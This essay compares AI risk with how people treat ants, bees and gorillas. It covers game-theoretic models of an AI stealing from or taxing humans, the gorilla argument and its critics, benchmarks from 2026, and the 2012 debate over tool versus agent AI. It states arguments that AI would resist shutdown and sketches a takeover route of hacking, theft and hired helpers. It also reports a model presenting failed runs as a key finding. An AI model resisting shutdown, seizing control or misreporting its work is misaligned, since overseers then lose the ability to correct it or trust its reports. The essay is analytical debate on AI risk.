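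When someone suggests that AI might trade with us instead of killing us, a stock reply is that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), writing on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, asked why we don't. Ants could do useful work for us, and we can't get that work by killing them. People who give the stock reply seem to assume that ants have nothing we want, and that we could take anything of theirs we did want.

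Grace estimates that a million ants would charge $5 a day. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat about 2 kilograms, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace adds $2 because the ants might need more than subsistence to give up foraging.

Grace estimates what they could do in return by looking at meat ants, which take weeks to strip an animal carcass. If a colony removes 1.5 kilograms in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a bread roll, which is about 50 grams, so a colony might keep the floor clean for $5 a day. Human cleaners cost about $35 an hour, so the ants would be cheaper if the job takes a person more than nine minutes.

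These are rough guesses, and cleaning a cafeteria floor is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people. They could be more useful clearing buildup from pipes, looking for leaks inside walls or carrying glue into cracks. We could even give them a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the house, which would save us the trouble of killing them.

Grace argues that we don't trade with ants mainly because we can't communicate with them. We can't tell them what we want done or offer them something in return. AI can communicate with us, so that obstacle would not apply. An AI might have many thoughts that we could never follow, but Grace argues that a simple deal, such as moving out of the way in exchange for safety, requires few shared concepts.

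Grace uses "communication" broadly, allowing that ants may also lack the concepts to understand an offer and the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. If the real obstacle is what ants can think, AI could face a similar obstacle with us. An AI might want work whose purpose no human could grasp. It might also decide that people are too unreliable to employ, since a few would accept its terms and then sabotage the work.

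Grace concedes another difference between ants and us, which makes trade with AI less likely. Ants can do many things that people can't, whereas humans may one day have no skill that AI lacks. Grace replies that this need not happen at the same time as AI becomes very powerful, so people might keep some niche uses for a while. Even someone with no useful skills could be worth paying to get out of the way. Unlike ants, we can talk, but we may also end up with nothing to sell, so the comparison is weak evidence either that AI would trade with us or that it wouldn't.

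### Animals that people can communicate with

People mostly don't trade even with the animals they can communicate with, so communication can't be the only obstacle to trade. A dog will work for treats, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds. A shared language makes trade possible, but a party with enough power can use it to give orders instead, as slave owners did with the people they enslaved.

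The stronger party may also find a cheaper way to get the work done. Hiring ants sounds attractive partly because nobody can build a robot as small and cheap as an ant. An AI that was very good at engineering might build machines that could do any human job for less than it costs to keep a human alive. Cars replaced working horses even though the horses understood their drivers well enough.

Some people answer that an AI could still gain from trading with us, because of Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. But *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that this law describes how to divide tasks to get the most output, and doesn't guarantee that anyone will earn enough to live on. Around 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today, although the world has plenty of richer people to trade with.

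Yudkowsky objects that the principle also assumes both sides will continue to exist. It compares trading only with leaving each other alone, but the stronger side may be able to remove the weaker side and take its land. Suppose a village's work is worth $10 a day to an AI, and machines on the village's land would earn the AI $50 a day. Trading with the village is $10 a day better than ignoring it, as the principle implies. But taking the land is $40 a day better than trading, unless the villagers can make it expensive to remove them. Europeans traded with Native Americans but also took their land, which was often worth more to the Europeans than the trade.

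Even if the ants under a building site offered to sweep floors, the owner would still weigh the value of the sweeping against that of the building.

### A game in which the AI can trade or steal

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) asks what an AI would gain by robbing us. Thompson imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips and cares nothing for human welfare. It needs zinc, which humans own.

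In the basic version, the AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, humans can do nothing, or they can take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity. The AI gets S if it steals and goes unpunished, E if it buys, and −P if it steals and is punished, where S > E > −P. Humans lose H if they do nothing about a theft and C if they punish it. If C is less than H, humans would punish a theft, and the AI can foresee this, so it buys the zinc. If C is greater than H, humans would not punish a theft, so the AI steals.

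Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish, but that people can move their production to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. If the AI steals everything, it gets S once and a smaller amount, s, in every later period, because people have left. Alternatively, it can skim, taking a moderate amount T each period and leaving people enough that they stay. Let δ be the value that the AI puts today on one unit of zinc arriving next period. Skimming forever is worth T / (1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs / (1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good when

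δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is the present value of what the AI later loses by stealing, and the right side is what it gains immediately. For example, if S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI will skim as long as δ is at least 60/90, or two thirds.

Thompson next considers an AI with no rivals. People now have nowhere else to go, but the same inequality applies because people who have lost everything have less reason to produce more. The AI therefore does better by taxing them than by taking everything. The economist Mancur Olson used this reasoning to explain why a secure autocrat may tax subjects moderately instead of plundering them. Thompson expects AI to be patient because it can keep backup copies of itself and has no natural lifespan.

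In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Humans move first and can produce only enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. An AI that wants more zinc has to pay in advance, and it will if βE ≥ I, where I is what it gets by ignoring humans and β is the value it puts now on a unit that arrives after the wait. Humans then deliver the zinc, because otherwise the AI would seize what little they have. If the AI is too impatient to pay, it ignores them and they live at subsistence level. A patient AI in this game pays the full price, which is better for people than paying tax forever, although Thompson describes human welfare as getting worse with each version.

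Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI and humans who can neither credibly punish it nor leave. Humans could avoid that outcome and still fare badly. Thompson accepts that the AI that taxes them might be a slave owner, and argues that a patient one would provide food, health care and education if these raised output.

The result depends above all on human output staying valuable to the AI. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote using comparative advantage, arguing that even an AI that is better than humans at producing zinc may have more important uses for its computing power, such as designing nanomachines. But none of the games lets the AI take over the mine and run it with its own machines.

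Suppose we add that option to the taxation game. The AI loses 500 once when it replaces people, and from the next period on it earns 60 per period, compared with 40 from taxing them. Replacement is therefore worth 60δ / (1 − δ) − 500. With the earlier numbers, the AI steals if δ is below about 0.67, taxes people if δ is between 0.67 and 0.96, and replaces them if δ is above 0.96. Patience protects people in Thompson's version, but here a very patient AI is the most dangerous kind, because it will accept a large one-time loss in return for a small gain that lasts.

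Thompson also discusses an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, as in Hawking's valley. People might be able to bribe it to stop, and the worse the harm, the more reason they have to find something to offer. But they may have nothing it wants, just as the ants in the valley have every reason to bribe the engineer and nothing to offer.

Bees are a closer analogy than ants for the people in Thompson's taxation game. A beekeeper takes honey and keeps the hive alive so it will make more. This gives the bees some protection as long as keeping them is the best way to get honey.

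### What it would mean for humans to serve ants

Many researchers hope to align superhuman AI, which means getting it to act as people want. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer assumes that they can succeed and asks whether we would like the result. The worry is that such an AI would have options that don't fit our concepts, so we couldn't give it sensible instructions about them. A human author can't describe an option that no human could think of, so Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans, and writes seven short memoirs by those humans. Alignment here means doing what the ants want, as the ants understand it, which may differ from what humans think is good for ants.

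| Memoir | What the humans do | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters | Disease destroys colonies, and nobody has studied disease |
| 2 | Act freely to get the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| 3 | Study the world in their spare time, but stick to the old tasks | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
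| 4 | Give the ants information, but never intervene | They can explain where food is, but not what an infection is |
| 5 | Act on their own theories, but only in ways ants would recognize | They lead infected ants away, but can't use an antifungal |
| 6 | Do anything that leaves the anthill unchanged | They expand through the galaxy to protect ants, which have to stay on Earth |
| 7 | Work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council disagrees about the answer and puts ants on very fast spaceships |

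If the ants limit humans to what ants can understand, they lose most of the benefit of such capable servants, but if they allow more, they lose control over what happens. The ants could not have foreseen the anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterward. This differs from the usual stories about badly chosen goals, such as an AI that turns everything into paperclips, where we can see the mistake as soon as someone points it out. The seventh arrangement is the most ambitious, but Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want from relativity, since an ant that understood it would be a different creature.

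Conitzer acknowledges but sets aside several disanalogies. Ants could never have brought humans under their control. Ants and humans both evolved, whereas people build AI. The humans in the memoirs have somehow learned to write, and may be too primitive to have invented spears. Conitzer also leaves out whether it would be wrong to make humans serve ants and whether anyone could achieve such alignment in practice. The chapter is only about what life would be like once the arrangement was in place, and none of these points changes that.

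The same points can matter a great deal to other claims. The fact that people build AI is irrelevant to Conitzer's argument, but it may be the best objection to the claim that AI would be indifferent to us, because builders can try to shape what an AI cares about. It also affects the claim about trade, because a new AI would depend on power plants and chip factories that people run. Humans would therefore start with something to sell, whereas humans never depended on ants in this way. Replying "but we aren't ants" achieves little unless the critic also says which claim they dispute and how the difference affects it.

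Grace and Conitzer also disagree less than they may seem to about whether a much less intelligent party can communicate with a more intelligent one. Grace's argument requires only enough communication to make an offer, while Conitzer's requires enough for the weaker party to direct the stronger one. In the fourth memoir, humans manage to tell the ants where to find food, which might be enough to strike a bargain but doesn't help against the fungus.

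Conitzer considers the size of the gap the most important difference. The memoirs depend on ants being unable to understand what is going on, however patiently anyone explains it. Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have a smaller gap in mind, perhaps without realizing it. They may expect AI to surpass us only slightly, so that a talented person could almost match it on any single topic after a lifetime of study. Conitzer doubts this, because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit, and because quantum physics already seems to strain our understanding.

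Conitzer thinks it more realistic that AI will surpass us in some respects, such as speed or engineering, while its general understanding stays worse than ours in others. Such an AI might release an organism that kills everyone, even if it couldn't keep itself running for a year afterward. Researchers might also be thinking of an AI that imitates people well but understands little, one that is not superintelligent but can build something that is, or one that far surpasses us intellectually but has no access to what it feels like to be human. Alignment methods that would not help ants deal with humans could still be useful in these cases.

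A superhuman AI could still be able to explain its work to us, in which case it would not be as far ahead of us as we are of ants. Harris predicts that machines will exceed us in ways we can't imagine, but his main example is an AI no smarter than a team of university researchers that thinks a million times faster, and so does 20,000 years of work in a week. People could not keep up with that AI, but they could work through any one of its results. An ant could not work through the plans for a dam, however much time it had.

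## Gorillas, and the charge that intelligence-gap comparisons assume their conclusion

Gorillas are far stronger than we are and much more like us than ants are, but their survival in the wild depends mainly on whether people clear their forests, hunt them or protect them. Comparing humans to gorillas is an intelligence-gap analogy, which uses how a more capable party treats a less capable one to predict how AI would treat us. The comparison is about control, rather than the indifference people usually have in mind when they bring up ants.

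*The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (Brock, 2026) attacks the comparison and quotes a well-known version of it from a 2015 radio interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom said that intelligence accounts for our power relative to other animals, and that the fate of gorillas depends on what humans do. He added that machines more intelligent than humans "also could be very powerful relative to us." In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point about chimpanzees, which he says survive only because we allow it.

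The argument is now common enough to have a name, the gorilla problem. In *Which AI Risks Matter?*, Campanella (2024) bases it on ancestry. The human lineage split purely by chance from the ancestors of today's gorillas some ten million years ago, and the two species still share almost 98% of their genes. We might likewise create something that pushes us aside.

In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

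1. Humans largely control what happens to gorillas, and gorillas do not control what happens to humans.
2. Humans have this control because they are more intelligent than gorillas.
3. If greater intelligence gave humans control over gorillas, then machines that exceeded human intelligence by enough could get control over humans.
4. People may build such machines.
5. So people may build machines that could control what happens to humans.

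The conclusion is about what the machines could do, so anyone who predicts a disaster also needs a premise about what the machines would try to do. Russell's premise is that developers give machines fixed objectives, that nobody can specify an objective completely, and that a machine with almost any objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Few people dispute the first premise, but there are awkward cases. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a conference talk, points out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, and argues that an AI on a server would also have to rely on talking. It adds that when Australian soldiers tried to cull emus with machine guns in the 1930s, the birds scattered and got away. But the cat is a poor stand-in for people, who, unlike a cat, can understand threats, bribes and lies. And farmers later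 killed tens of thousands of emus for government bounties. The first premise is about who decides the fate of a species in the long run, so it can hold even if the more intelligent side loses some encounters.

### What Brock says is missing

Brock grants that the gorilla analogy gives listeners a picture of helplessness, but objects that it doesn't identify the capacities that would make us helpless. In the podcast interviews that prompted the essay, guests start with software that is better at some task and call it smarter in general. They then treat it as able to pursue a future of its own choosing. These are separate claims, and the word "smarter" makes them sound like one. Brock wants proponents to say what the machine could do, and how that would give it power over people who resist.

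Brock also objects to sliding from the engineer's sense of "goal" to the human one. A program can choose actions that lead toward an outcome without caring about that outcome, and it can resist interruption without fearing death. This is right, but it doesn't weaken the gorilla argument. Russell agrees that the machine need not want to stay alive. He thinks it would resist being switched off because that would keep it from finishing its task, and people would have the same problem whether or not the machine felt anything.

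The first objection is the serious one. Whether it amounts to a charge of begging the question depends on what "more intelligent" means.

### Two meanings of "more intelligent"

Suppose a football coach predicts that the Reds will beat the Blues because the Reds are better. If "better" just means "would win", the coach has given no reason for the prediction. If it means that the Reds run faster and pass more accurately, the coach has given a reason that other people can check, for instance by timing the players and looking up whether faster teams usually win.

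The gorilla argument has the same two readings. If "more intelligent" means "more able to gain control", the second premise becomes that humans control gorillas because humans are more able to gain control, which is true but explains nothing. The third premise becomes obvious too. The argument then depends on the fourth premise, that people may build machines more able to gain control than we are. This restates the conclusion, so anyone who accepts it without a further reason is begging the question.

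Alternatively, "more intelligent" can refer to abilities that we can measure without looking at who controls whom, such as how quickly someone learns a new skill. The argument is then not circular, but its second premise becomes a claim about why humans came to dominate, and its third a claim that what made humans dominant would also work against them. Either claim could be false, so the argument has to explain how these abilities lead to control.

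People can also switch between the two meanings of "intelligence" without noticing. The first three premises sound obvious if it means power, and the fourth sounds well supported if it means test scores, which go up every few months. But nobody has then shown that what the tests measure is what gave humans control. Strictly speaking, this fault is equivocation, using a word in two senses as if it had one, and it is close to what annoys Brock about the podcasts.

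Researchers use definitions of intelligence that differ in how much power they include. Brock cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. That definition implies nothing about control. Brock also cites Bostrom, who in another work treats intelligence roughly as skill at finding means to an end. This is closer to power, since a being that is good at finding means to its ends will often achieve them. But a being can have this skill and still lack effective means. A prisoner may work out the best possible escape plan and still have only a 1% chance of escaping.

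*The Problem* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, goes further by defining artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones." An AI that surpassed all of humanity in military capacity could defeat us almost by definition, so the question is whether anyone can build one.

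MIRI gives reasons to think so that do not assume the conclusion. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Evolution could not easily give us bigger brains, because they would have required a wider birth canal, which would have made it harder to walk upright. A developer, however, can often add computing power by connecting more chips. But this evidence is mostly about speed and mental tasks, and thinking faster than every general would not by itself give a machine control of an army. MIRI's reasons still leave out the step that Brock asks for, and a generous definition makes that omission easy to overlook.

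A proponent could fill the gap with a chain of steps. If an AI is better than any person at finding flaws in software, it can break into computers. It can then steal money and secrets, and use both to get people to do physical work for it. With enough helpers and machines, it no longer needs its developers' permission to keep running. A sceptic can attack any link, for example by arguing that banks would notice the thefts. The two sides would then be arguing about banks and software, and the gorilla comparison would only illustrate the result.

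### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Some critics, such as Kelly (2017) in *The AI Cargo Cult*, think the argument fails earlier because "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Kelly complains that people picture intelligence like loudness, as a single scale with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius further along and AI eventually louder than everyone. If that were right, he argues, we could rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla from least to most intelligent, and nobody has evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do.

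The psychologist Steven Pinker took a similar view in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson published the first round in full in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). In it, Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A strategy that is intelligent for winning a basketball game is stupid for losing it on purpose, so he thinks there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He expects no superintelligence, only "better and better gadgets." He also says that defining general AI as "smarter than humans in every way" begs the question of what "smarter" means. This is mainly a complaint that the word is undefined. It becomes a charge of circular reasoning only if someone draws a conclusion already built into the word.

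A reader objected that Pinker himself defends *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from intelligence tests because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker replies by comparing *g* to an overall score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers may tend to be good at fencing and shooting, but the score doesn't explain how bodies work, and nobody could use it to design a superathlete. He adds that if superintelligence meant extremely high scores on intelligence tests, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

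The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give the most careful version of the objection. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals across many environments. They accept that it can be more or less general, but they deny that anyone can turn it into a single number without making arbitrary choices. Someone would have to list the types of task, decide how much each counts, and combine the results. For any such method, another about as plausible would produce a very different score.

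For example, suppose an AI scores 9 out of 10 for planning and 3 for handling objects, while a person scores 5 and 8. If planning counts for 70% of intelligence and handling objects for 30%, the AI gets 7.2 overall and the person 5.9. Swapping the weights gives the AI 4.8 and the person 7.1. Neither weighting is the correct one, so there is no fact about which is more intelligent overall.

The trouble disappears if the AI scores 9 for both. It is then ahead however much each ability counts, so we don't need a single scale to compare them. Russell argues against Kelly that a machine could exceed us in every relevant dimension. Superhuman AI comes close to this case by definition. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this case will arise. They argue that AI works so differently from a brain that people will probably keep some strengths, even against machines that are very good at most of the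 things professors value.

Russell's second reply does not depend on the AI being ahead of humans in every ability. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, and "smarter than a chimpanzee" means nothing. Russell remarks that this is cold comfort to the chimpanzees. Humans control what happens to them, even though chimpanzees have an advantage in one kind of thinking and nobody can rank the two species on a single scale without arbitrary choices.

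This is a good answer to Kelly, but it changes the argument. If control does not depend on overall rank, it must depend on being better at some particular things. The second premise should then be that humans control gorillas because humans are better at things such as making tools, planning and working together. The fourth should be that people may build machines that are better than humans at the same things. The new version needs no scale of intelligence. It also isn't circular, because we can test an AI's planning without first finding out whether it could overpower us. Its proponents must also say which abilities matter.

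Kelly also argues that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class beat people at every physical feat, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything. He expects the same of AI. But no single human invention does everything a gorilla can, and that does not protect gorillas. If AI systems with different strengths worked together, people could lose control to the whole group. If the systems worked separately or against each other, people could use some of them to restrain the rest. Kelly's observation therefore shifts the question to whether many machines would cooperate, rather than how good one machine is.

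### Culture and cooperation as the source of human power

A rival explanation also emphasizes cooperation. It holds that humans control gorillas because they pass on what they learn and work together in large numbers. People with brains much like ours have existed for well over 100,000 years, but for nearly all of that time they could not have wiped out the gorillas or set up parks to save them. They gained that power by accumulating guns, saws, roads, laws and markets, which nobody invented alone.

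Individual intelligence is often of little use without that inherited knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. The explorers had been eating nardoo, a local plant, probably without the preparation that made it safe. They were no less intelligent than their neighbours, but they lacked knowledge that the Yandruwandha had built up over generations.

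This weakens the second premise, but intelligence may still have been necessary. Gorillas live in groups and learn from each other, yet they have not built up anything like human technology, partly because humans are better at imitating, talking and planning. Intelligence may have given humans control indirectly, by letting them accumulate knowledge. In that case, the third premise holds only if AI can accumulate knowledge too.

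AI has some clear advantages here. Developers train it on a large share of what people have written, so it starts with much of our culture. It can also work with copies of itself. Aaronson asks us to imagine an AI that thinks just as Albert Einstein did, but a thousand times faster. He then adds similar versions of other scientists and artists, each able to talk to thousands of sped-up copies of itself and of the others. He suggests that these AIs would soon be the main intellectual force on Earth, leaving people little to do except understand the results and carry them out.

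Pinker thinks the fast Einstein's speed would add little. Einstein advised that only a world government could save humanity, and Pinker argues that getting such advice in seconds would not make it better. He adds that a thousandfold increase in speed is a small gain if the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. Aaronson answers that a fast copy of Einstein would, by assumption, be as good as the original at finding shortcuts through those theories, and would also be faster.

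Pinker's better objection, which also came up about chess, is that scientists have to wait for data. Particle accelerators and clinical trials take time to produce it, so making scientists a thousand times faster would not speed up science a thousandfold. Kelly calls the opposite belief "thinkism". He says that physicists who became 1,000 times smarter but had no collider would learn nothing new about subatomic particles. That seems a little too strong, since smarter physicists might notice something in old data, but both writers are right that discovery takes more than thinking.

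How much this limits an AI depends on what it needs to discover. The people who endangered gorillas used guns and saws that other people already made, and did not need new physics. An AI trying to gain control could also start with existing technology, and would need to wait for experiments only when its plan required something new.

The cultural explanation also makes the comparison less favourable to AI. Gorillas face a whole civilisation rather than a lone clever human, so an AI in our position toward gorillas would have to surpass organised humanity, which is much harder than surpassing any one person. Bostrom anticipated this in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, where he describes a machine that first reaches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity and eventually goes far beyond it. But evidence that a model outperforms individual experts is not evidence that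 it matches humanity's combined capability.

People would also share in the AI's culture to some extent, because we can read and use what an AI writes for as long as we can understand it. Gorillas can't read our engineering manuals. People also build AI and supply its electricity, whereas gorillas did nothing like that for humans. These differences give us ways to keep control that gorillas never had, at least while we can still follow what the AI is doing.

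### Whether the sceptics assume limits on AI

Russell thinks the sceptics have the heavier burden of proof. He says they have given no reason why superintelligent AI must stay under our control, and have not even tried to show that nobody will ever build it. A sceptic who calls the risk small only because they believe AI will always be less intelligent than we are is also begging the question, since worried people have no reason to grant that premise.

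This reply applies to some of Kelly's remarks. He argues that nothing physical is infinite, so intelligence must have a limit, and then asks what evidence we have that the limit is not us. But a limit could exist and still be far above us. Russell lists a similar appeal to infinity among arguments that hardly merit refutation. Aaronson gives reasons to expect that intelligence can exceed ours. Like MIRI, he points to biological limits on human brain size, and he adds that evolution did not shape the brain for algebraic number theory.

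Kelly also has an argument that doesn't beg the question and that we can check. He says engineers have to make trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist, much as a Swiss Army knife is worse at sawing than a proper saw. Trade-offs are unavoidable when resources are fixed, but with far more resources, a generalist can beat the old specialists at their own jobs, as a modern phone outdoes a pocket calculator and an early digital camera. Kelly would need to show that AI developers will run out of resources before their general systems overtake us.

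Pinker had compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can define and would recognize, but which do not come from any single real phenomenon. Aaronson took this as an admission that the idea makes sense and that the dispute is over whether such a thing is physically possible. Pinker eventually made the more modest claim that plenty of possible things never get built. He gave the example of nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which people in the 1960s predicted but which would be very hard to make and of doubtful benefit. Aaronson replied by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who asks why one device would ever send messages, play music, store books and do difficult calculations. The sceptic would have been right that each of these was hard, but computers now do all of them.

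So far, general-purpose AI looks more like the computer than the vacuum cleaner, although Pinker had expected separate gadgets for separate jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes giving the same Anthropic model very different jobs. It turned a tiny keyboard into a games console, wrote a business plan that would have impressed Mollick coming from a team of MBA students, and rebuilt a famously hard 1941 literature course as a website. These results count against the idea that breadth itself is a fantasy, but they don't show that such a model could take control of anything.

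Russell's demand also goes too far. Someone who thinks we have a 95% chance of keeping control does not have to show that we are certain to keep it. They should give reasons for the 95%, just as someone who expects catastrophe should give reasons for expecting it. It would be unfair to treat either side's number as the default and ask only the other side for evidence.

### How uneven AI's abilities are in late 2026

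Both sides expected AI's abilities to be uneven at first. MIRI predicted that weak AIs would have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", while strong ones would fall well outside the human range. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this mix strange intelligence and expect it to last.

The strongest results are in mathematics and related fields. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI have affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the forces between subatomic particles. The written version is 1,147 pages long. In 2022, Aaronson said that language models might or might not produce original mathematical proofs by the end of the decade. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical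 physics. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

AI models have done less well at ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round of a test of models on Epoch AI's own work, which included designing graphics and planning research. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The top scorers, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models fell short in November, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capabilities.

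Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning most of the time. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, at least as well as a paid professional.

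| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra scores 98% |
| ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test | GPT-6 Astra scores 100% |
| Slay the Spire at base difficulty | The best models win over 90% of runs |
| Epoch's own work, November 2026 | None of six models meets the employee standard |
| Remote Labor Index | Fable 5 completes 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent at the index's release |

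These results support Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning about single numbers. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks into one score, yet a top score did not mean a model could do Epoch's own work. The ranking can also depend on the subject, so a mathematician and a programmer could reasonably disagree about which model is smarter. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

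Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that neither a bizarre mistake nor an excellent score on one kind of task shows whether a system has broad ability. Humans have broad ability and still fall for optical illusions. Russell mocks the argument that there is no reason to worry about superhuman AI because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and never took over the world. He is right that the example proves nothing about more general systems, but it does show that being superhuman at something is not enough to take over the world.

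The gorilla argument depends mainly on whether AI is strong at the things that lead to control. AI's cybersecurity results are worrying because breaking into computers is the first link in the chain described earlier. Its ability to make money looks less certain. When Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments, then estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick stopped the experiment before the business launched, and suspected that the business would need a few hours of human work a week.

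The models also seem poor at noticing problems in their own work. In one of Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit set so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.2's first version of the literature course was accurate but joyless, and its second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but it had not spotted any of them itself.

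An AI trying to take control against people's wishes could not count on a helpful professor to point out its mistakes. This weakness is a better reason to feel reassured about present models than the lack of a single scale of intelligence, but it may not last. Epoch has already dropped one chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Even an AI with this weakness could do enormous damage, because killing people may take much less judgment than ruling them, as Conitzer's example of a released organism shows.

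## AI as a tool, and the 2012 exchange that named reference class tennis

The comparisons with grandmasters, ants and gorillas all treat AI as a separate agent with its own aims. People who compare AI to a tool reject that assumption. A map program can be far better than you at finding routes, but you still decide where to go.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended the view of AI as a tool in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted in May 2012. He criticised the institute, a nonprofit that later became MIRI, partly for assuming that advanced AI would have goals. The dispute was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual work. AGI need not be superhuman, but both sides mostly had very powerful systems in mind.

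### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps. In a passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), he says that the program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. If you don't like the route, you can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no reason to trick you, because it isn't trying to make you go anywhere.

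He said that a tool and an agent differ in one instruction. Both first calculate, from a fixed set of data, which action would maximize some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. For example, a tool for a shop might report that cutting the price of umbrellas by 10% would bring in the most profit this week, while an agent would change the price. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can replace "do it" with "explain it". IBM's program Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also just list its top answers with a score for each.

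Karnofsky's tool has no goals, unlike what many writers call an oracle, which answers questions but also has goals. People would have to confine an oracle or design its goals very carefully. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, but it would not mislead anyone on purpose.

He thought this should be the default picture of AGI for two reasons. The first relied on a reference class, since practically all software so far can run as a tool and most of it does. The second was that intelligence seemed to him, though he was not highly confident, to involve listing possible actions and scoring them before doing any of them, so a programmer could stop the process before it acted. This second reason begins to describe a mechanism, which people can examine without relying on the Google Maps example.

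Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore any available theories of safe AI, so the remedy was security measures to stop people launching such agents. That is a fair answer to an institute working on those theories, but it doesn't support his forecast, because it gives no reason to think developers would stick to tools.

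### Yudkowsky's objections to the design

Karnofsky had sketched a tool AI that goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome of each and reports the best. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. It has to take shortcuts, and on harder problems the choice of shortcuts affects the answer. Researchers needed about 30 years and new algorithms to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position. An AI that produced better plans than ours would also need to do original research, which would make it much less like Google Maps.

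Explaining the plan is also difficult. Suppose an AI recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. If the user asks why, there may be no answer that a human could check. Developers could require the AI to choose plans that people will understand, but then it has to predict how people will react to what it tells them. A reader called Viliam_Bur gave an example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI reports that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost, although the AI did nothing but give a report.

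An AI needs some knowledge of what people value even to list a plan's side effects. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. Every plan has countless effects, and nobody could read them all, so an AI that didn't know the music mattered might leave its destruction off the list.

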